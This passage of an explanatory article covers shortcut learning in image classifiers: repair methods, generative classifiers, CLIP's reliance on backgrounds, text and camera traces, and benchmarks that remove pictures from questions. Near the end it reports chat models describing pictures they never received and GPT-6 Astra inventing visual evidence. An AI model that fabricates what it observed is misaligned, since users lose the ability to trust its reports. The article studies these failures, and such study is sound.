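| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% |

Neither method helped much here, and both did worse than ordinary training on CelebA. One reason may be that Li and colleagues ignored the groups when choosing the settings and used accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, which are held out for comparing versions of a classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the researchers who developed such methods tuned them on validation sets with many exceptions. Methods that need no group labels in training may therefore still depend on those labels for choosing settings.

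### Repairs with eight exceptions

Waterbirds has 240 exceptions in its training set and many more in its validation set. In their April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested repairs under much harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures, with eight from each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with two from each.

Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the classifier. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the cue, and removes the part of those numbers that lies along it for every picture. RR-ClArC instead adds a penalty to the loss when the classifier's output is sensitive to that direction.

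The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher then decides whether the true label has changed as well. If the generator has only made a watermark bolder and the classifier now predicts "smiling", the teacher labels the person as still not smiling. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label, as a new example of a watermark without a smile.

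The table gives worst-group accuracies. In the first four rows, the cue misleads equally often in both classes.

| Task and spurious cue | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
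| Blond hair; sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did badly on the squares, but Delzer and Bender gave it no new pictures. To treat all the methods alike, they reused pictures from the original training, usually only 32. The network already classified almost all of these correctly, so they had almost no effect on the last layer. Last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy on the follicles, where there were 93 pictures per group. The network started with 81.6% accuracy on those pictures, so there were more errors to correct.

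CFKD had the highest adjusted accuracy on six of the nine datasets, though it did not improve results on another version of the cancer data. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be valuable. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other four methods had no such teacher, although all received correct group labels for these results.

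The researchers tried to get those labels by sorting heatmaps instead. This worked almost perfectly for the squares but produced no usable groups for blond hair. On some other datasets, many of the labels for the rare groups were wrong.

The tiny validation sets caused another problem. With two pictures from a rare group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right about 40% of such pictures will get both right 16% of the time. If a developer tries 20 settings that are all this poor, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

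1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

In practice, different settings give related results, so the chance will usually be lower. But Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were often much too high, especially for methods with many settings to try. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had fewer settings, which reduced this risk.

### Classifiers that model the whole picture

Li and colleagues tried a different approach. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, so it can stop learning once a few cues predict the label. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture would be under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label:

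P(label | picture) ∝ P(picture | label) × P(label)

It has to model both the bird and the background to do this well. In the experiment with online comments, the adjustments did not shrink the way they had for the ordinary classifier.

To classify pictures, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model. They added noise to a picture and had the model predict that noise, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". They repeated this with different noise and chose the label with the smaller average error.

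| Test | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, average | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Cancer in tissue, new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The generative classifier's Waterbirds result is impressive because nobody had to specify the cue. But its average accuracy also rose by eight points, so it may have just learned the whole task better. The CelebA result is better evidence that it relied less on the cue, because worst-group accuracy rose while average accuracy fell slightly. However, training an ordinary network on equal numbers of CelebA images from each class raised worst-group accuracy to 68.9%, almost as high as the generative classifier's.

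The diffusion model also had 395 million weights, about 15 times as many as the smallest ordinary network. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result.

A classifier that models both cues can still get the label wrong if the misleading cue is stronger. Suppose a duck is standing in a forest. The forest favours "landbird" by 19 to 1, but the duck's shape is 1,000 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and the two cues are independent within each class, the combined odds are about 53 to 1 for "waterbird". In the invented wolf collection, though, snow gave odds of 19 to 1 and shape only 9 to 1, so a generative classifier with those two cues would also call a dog in the snow a wolf.

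Li and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation with one genuine cue, one spurious cue that was right 90% of the time, and many irrelevant numbers. When the genuine cue was very consistent, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the spurious one after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the genuine cue four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on average and on the exceptions. Diffusion classifiers are also very slow because they process each picture many times for every label, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractically high.

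### What someone still has to supply

Most of these repairs need someone to identify the cue or supply pictures that break its link with the label. The identification does not have to be exact. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute.

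But listing every possible cue soon becomes impractical. With two classes and *c* yes-or-no cues, there are 2^(c+1) groups, so the five attributes in that experiment gave 64. Ten attributes would give 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds training set would average just over two pictures per group.

If the training data contain no exceptions, group DRO can't calculate a loss for the missing groups, and equal sampling has no pictures to draw from them. Last-layer retraining can still work if the network has learned the right features, but the developer must find balanced pictures elsewhere. Delzer and Bender report that CFKD has worked in this situation because it makes its own exceptions by altering pictures, but an expert has to judge the results.

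A generative classifier can train without any of this help, but its developer would still need real exceptions to check whether it had avoided the shortcut.

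## Large pretrained models and whether more data removes the problem

A large enough training collection might contain plenty of exceptions to a spurious cue without anyone looking for them. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument for why a network from about 2017 was unlikely to repeat the mistake in the tank story.

### The argument from scale

Developers usually train a network on altered copies of each picture as well as the original, which is called data augmentation. They crop, flip, recolour, compress, brighten or darken the picture. Every copy of a dog picture is still labelled "dog", so a network that relied on brightness would keep making mistakes on the copies.

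ImageNet's pictures also come from many people, places and cameras, and the network has to separate 1,000 classes at once. A network can use snow to tell wolves from dogs when those are the only labels, but not to tell wolves from Arctic foxes, so it has to learn something about the animals. A developer with only a few hundred pictures usually starts from a network pretrained in this way.

Branwen doubts that skewed collections are a particularly common or serious problem, because people routinely use these networks in new settings with considerable success. He cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier trained on ImageNet was 57% accurate there and 36% on PASCAL VOC. He views this optimistically, since accuracy did not fall to near zero in any comparison of this kind. He also expects systems in use to correct themselves, because each mistake can become a new training example, but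 that only works if someone notices the mistake and labels it.

If the invented wolf collection had 100 times as many photographs, it would have 47,500 wolves and 2,500 dogs in snow, and the snow rule would still be 95% accurate. But 2,500 exceptions are much harder to memorise than 25, so training on them would keep pushing the network to use the animal's shape. More pictures with the same mixture therefore help if shape is a good enough cue to classify the exceptions correctly, but not if snow really is the better guide in the collection.

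Having many classes makes a shared cue weaker but not useless. If snow is a common background for 20 of the 1,000 classes, it still rules out the other 980. Some cues also appear almost entirely with one class. The networks that mistook bird feeders for hummingbirds had all learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Learning from captions

Developers have since moved to much larger collections, in which captions replace the fixed list of labels. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions on the internet. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives their similarity.

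Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the captions of other pictures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analyse a simplified version in which the main part of the loss is the average, over all mismatched pairs, of

s_ij − s_ii

Here *s*_ii is the similarity between picture *i* and its own caption, and *s*_ij is its similarity to the caption of picture *j*. To classify a new picture, a developer writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a vulture", and picks the label whose caption is most similar to the picture.

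Anything that helps match a picture to its caption reduces the loss. If the caption is "polar bear on the ice", the ice is as useful as the bear. A company name painted on a lorry may also appear in the caption, and would then distinguish that caption from thousands of others.

Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background teach a model to keep it separate from the object. They trained CLIP models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which usually had a background of a particular colour. Some captions named only the object and others also named the colour. Neither kind made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary training on labels.

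They also prove that a simplified CLIP model can fail in this way. Suppose the genuine cue has an average strength of 1 and a typical variation of 1, while the background cue is at least 1.5 times as strong, varies less, and almost always matches the label. If the model is large, it will very probably misclassify at least about half of the images whose background doesn't match the label. Real photographs have many more than two cues, and CLIP's networks are more complicated than the ones in the proof, so the theorem doesn't estimate how often real models fail. It does show that training a model to match images with captions doesn't automatically prevent this failure.

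### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

A shortcut in a pretrained model can spread to every classifier that developers build on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts in models trained without labels for the task. (The figures here come from their preprint; a journal version followed in 2025.)

One of their cases repeats the design of the early COVID-19 detectors but adds a pretrained model. They fitted a classifier to the output of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical pictures and captions. All the COVID-19 X-rays came from a collection on GitHub. Most of the other X-rays came from NIH, but some came from the same GitHub collection.

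The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It got every NIH picture right, but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub pictures without COVID-19 as showing the disease. The test included only 25 of those GitHub pictures, so the classifier made about ten mistakes, and the true error rate for such pictures could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even a 20% rate would be a serious problem in a hospital.

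The researchers used BiLRP to find out what PubMedCLIP had contributed. BiLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to explain why a model gives two pictures similar lists of numbers. It divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each picture. For example, if the model represents one X-ray by the numbers 3 and 1 and another by 2 and 1, their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the first number in each list comes entirely from printed text and the second from the lungs, the text accounts for 6 of the 7.

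In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays shown, the similarity came largely from text-like annotations in both pictures. This analysis used the model's output directly, so the classifier's training can't have caused the result. The analysis is weaker evidence that text caused the ten false alarms, because the GitHub pictures without COVID-19 may have been harder to classify than the NIH ones.

The researchers tested the effect of text more directly on ordinary photographs. They built classifiers for eight kinds of truck using the output of CLIP and of two models trained on pictures without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Then they added a logo like the one found on some garbage trucks to every test picture.

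| Model | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary training on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only the unmodified CLIP model lost much accuracy, and removing the early-layer features that responded most to text restored it. This is good evidence that CLIP relied on the logo, though a loss of only 4.5 points shows that it relied mostly on other things.

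SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness, which was that they learned to respond to people. They are trained to match two altered versions of the same picture, often different crops, and a person in the middle is usually enough to match them. When the task was to identify 16 kinds of fish, the similarity the models computed between photographs came from the people in them rather than the fish. On only the pictures with people, with the classes rebalanced, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%.

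Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. The contrast between CLIP and the other two models supports this, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. All the models used the fairly small ResNet-50 design, and a much larger model might behave differently.

### A factory inspector that preferred worse pictures

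Kauffmann and colleagues also studied anomaly detection, in which a program learns from pictures of products without defects and flags anything that looks different. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new picture with the training pictures pixel by pixel. It averaged an F1 score of 0.92 on five kinds of product, which were chosen because it did well on them. An F1 score is high only if the detector finds most of the defects and most of the products it flags are defective.

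An explanation of the detector's scores showed that it was using the defects, but also fine pixel-level variation in the background. The researchers then shrank the test pictures with a program that gave better image quality and smoothed out this variation. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture slightly before the detector received it raised the F1 score on the new pictures to 0.93.

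D2Neighbors contains no pretrained network, so we can't learn much about scale from it. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that does use one, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Part of the drop may have come from the threshold, as with the detectors of AI-generated art, because smoothing lowered D2Neighbors' scores for all pictures. A factory that changed its software without resetting the threshold would still miss the defects.

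### Polar bears on grass

The usual robustness tests suggested that CLIP had largely escaped the problems of ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues objected that researchers had designed those tests around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers, so the tests could miss other cues that a model trained on different data might have learned.

They therefore built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They downloaded several hundred recent photographs of each animal, removed the poor ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on backgrounds where the model did well and 5,926 on backgrounds where it did badly. The model recognised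 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

Drops like these are partly due to the backgrounds having been chosen with that same model, so results from the other models are a better guide to how general the problem is. In the table, the networks increase in size from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, and the last column is the error rate in unusual surroundings divided by the error rate in usual ones.

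| Training data | Network | Usual surroundings | Unusual surroundings | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| DFN-2B, filtered | ViT-L/14 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
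| ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger networks and networks trained on strictly filtered collections had smaller drops. The amount of data mattered much less. For ViT-L/14, going from LAION's collection of 400 million pairs to its collection of two billion reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. This may overstate the benefit, because the model used to choose the photographs was trained on the smaller collection.

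The last column is less encouraging, because unusual surroundings still nearly doubled the larger networks' error rate, even though these networks made fewer mistakes everywhere. Scale may therefore have improved recognition in general more than it reduced the background's influence. However, Wang and colleagues also compared the models after allowing for their accuracy in usual surroundings, and report that larger networks and cleaner data still helped.

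The ImageNet classifiers had smaller drops than most CLIP models, but this doesn't mean they are more robust in general. The test was built from a CLIP model's mistakes, while the earlier tests were built from the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. Each kind of model looks better on tests built from the other kind's mistakes, which suggests that changing the training data replaced some cues with others.

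Later work casts doubt on whether the background causes the gap at all. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), researchers masked out the background and found that the gap stayed nearly the same for some CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to changes in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar animals. For example, a vulture's wings are folded when it sits in a tree and spread when it flies. The jumping horses posed the same problem, because their outline changed along with the hurdle. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models do worse on less typical photographs, but it can't be used to measure how much of the loss comes from the background.

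### Traces of the camera

People can rarely tell which camera took a photograph or how heavily the file was compressed, but the pixels contain traces of both. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in the output of 47 pretrained image networks. They tested whether a simple classifier trained on each network's output could predict how a picture was taken or processed.

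With the best networks trained on captions, it could tell six levels of JPEG compression apart with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. For cameras, the researchers covered the middle 95% of each picture so that its subject couldn't reveal the answer. All the caption-trained networks then identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The networks clearly record some information about the camera, but usually not enough to identify the manufacturer.

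Whether these traces affect classification depends on how they are distributed among the classes. The researchers classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures and taking a vote among their labels. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.70 to the dogs in the training set and 0.68 to the wolves, and that sharing a compression level adds 0.05. If compression is unrelated to the animal, both classes get this increase equally often and it mostly cancels out. If only the wolves share the photograph's compression level, their similarity rises to 0.73 and the dog is misclassified as a wolf.

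The results followed this pattern. Mixing compression levels at random barely changed accuracy, but matching the levels to the right or wrong class changed accuracy considerably for some networks, most of all those trained on captions. The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for the other. When all the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, a network's accuracy could fall from nearly perfect to below 85%. The researchers acknowledge that these arrangements are extreme, but the COVID-19 collections, in which images with and without the disease mostly came from different sources, were nearly as extreme.

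*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) investigates where this sensitivity comes from. It measures the link between class and compression in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 in the standard version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Both links are weak, but networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression and camera. In this comparison, more pictures and more classes went with a stronger shortcut, although the networks' training also differed in minor ways.

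The researchers then controlled the link themselves by compressing ImageNet's training pictures in 22 different ways and varying how often a class received its own kind of compression. The network relied more on compression as the link grew stronger. Its accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same artificial link, so the shortcut would have raised its score on an internal test.

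Captions are similarly linked to cameras. In the LAION collection, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-type networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the link between caption and camera was weaker, natural or stronger. The type of camera interfered more with recognition when the link was stronger.

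Changing colours, blurring pictures and removing colour during training all reduce the traces, which supports Branwen's point about augmentation. The researchers also tried adding a layer to a finished network and training that layer to make compression hard to predict from its output. The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Interference is the difference in score between the arrangement that helps and the one that misleads.

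| Remedy | Interference from compression | Interference from camera type | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentation | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

The interference in this network was small even without a remedy. The added layer learned only about compression but also reduced interference from the camera, so nobody had to list every trace in advance. Networks trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive to the traces as those trained on photographs, perhaps because the generator had learned to imitate them.

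### Removing the picture from a question

Some chat models that accept pictures combine a CLIP image network with a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 labels to choose from. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% in usual surroundings to 39.7% in unusual ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. Both models are far behind those of 2026, so these figures don't show how well current models would do.

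Researchers have tested newer chat models mostly for a different shortcut, answering a question about a picture from the words alone. The simplest test is to remove the picture and ask again. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version with four conditions: the full input, the picture and answer options without the question, the question and options without the picture, and the options alone. The last condition tests whether the model can pick out the right answer without seeing the picture or the question.

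*MIRAGE* (March 2026) tested frontier models on benchmarks with and without the pictures. For every combination of model and benchmark tested, accuracy without the pictures was more than half the accuracy with them. The models also described pictures they had not received and reasoned from the descriptions.

A high ratio can also come from guessing. Suppose a model scores 45% on questions with four options, and guesses when the picture is missing. It will score about 25% without the picture, which is more than the 20 points the picture adds. The ratio is therefore more informative when researchers also report the score expected from guessing.

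*KMMMU* (April 2026), which presents a collection of Korean questions on many subjects, examines 60 that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the picture. In some, the text already supplied most of the information. In others, the model could eliminate the wrong options or rely on general knowledge of the subject. A model can therefore reach a correct answer without the picture through sound reasoning, and the fault is then in the question rather than in the model.

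Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (June 2026), open models' scores on the basic questions fell by 34 to 61 percentage points when the picture was missing. The researchers did not test commercial models this way, partly because of the cost.

The clearest result for a current model comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the pictures or other media and 6.6% without them. It attempted each task three times, and only four tasks were passed every time without the media. Many of the tasks it passed without the media were questions with two possible answers. Another asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model answered that a flash flood had, and invented uprooted trees and broken logs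 as evidence, which happened to match the picture.

Dividing 6.6 by 53.6 gives a ratio of 0.12, so GPT-6 Astra needed the media for most of what it got right on this benchmark. The ratio is far below those in *MIRAGE*, but the tasks and scoring were different, so the comparison can't show that models became less reliant on text between March and October.

*EngIntervene* (September 2026) replaced the pictures in engineering questions with plausible ones from other questions and tested five models. The models scored between 3.7 and 20.0 points lower than they did with no picture, because they described parts and connections from the wrong pictures. They were clearly using the pictures, even though they should have rejected them.

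None of these tests can detect whether a model identifies wolves by the snow around them. Removing the photograph removes both the wolf and the snow, so a model that relied entirely on snow would fail without the picture and appear to have relied on the animal.

### Which cues scale has weakened

The best evidence that scale helps concerns the kind of spurious cue already found in ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on pictures that contained a spurious cue but not the object, including 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP models resisted the cues better than linear classifiers did, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. That fits Branwen's prediction that a trick useful for only one class loses its value as training becomes broader.

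The same models did significantly worse when pictures contained text or when a label was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Ambiguous words are less of a problem for a classifier trained on a fixed list of labels, because the training pictures show which meaning is intended. Describing each label more fully helped, especially with text in pictures. These weaknesses come from learning through captions, and a larger collection of captions would not necessarily remove them.

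Large pretrained networks also retain traces of cameras and compression, but these do little harm unless they correlate with the classes. Whether they do depends largely on the smaller collection of pictures that a hospital or company adds later. If a developer takes all the positive pictures from one source, the problem can return, however many pictures the original network learned from.

There seems to be no published test of the 2026 chat models that changes only the background. Older benchmarks may not show whether these models rely on it, because the models may have trained on the test images. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier tests of robustness overlapped with CLIP's training data, and CounterAnimal, public since 2024, may be in the training data of newer models. A better test would use new photographs that no model could have learned from, showing each animal on several backgrounds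 with the same pose, size and lighting. Researchers could then ask GPT-6 Astra and its competitors to name the animal, and count how often the answer changed with the background.
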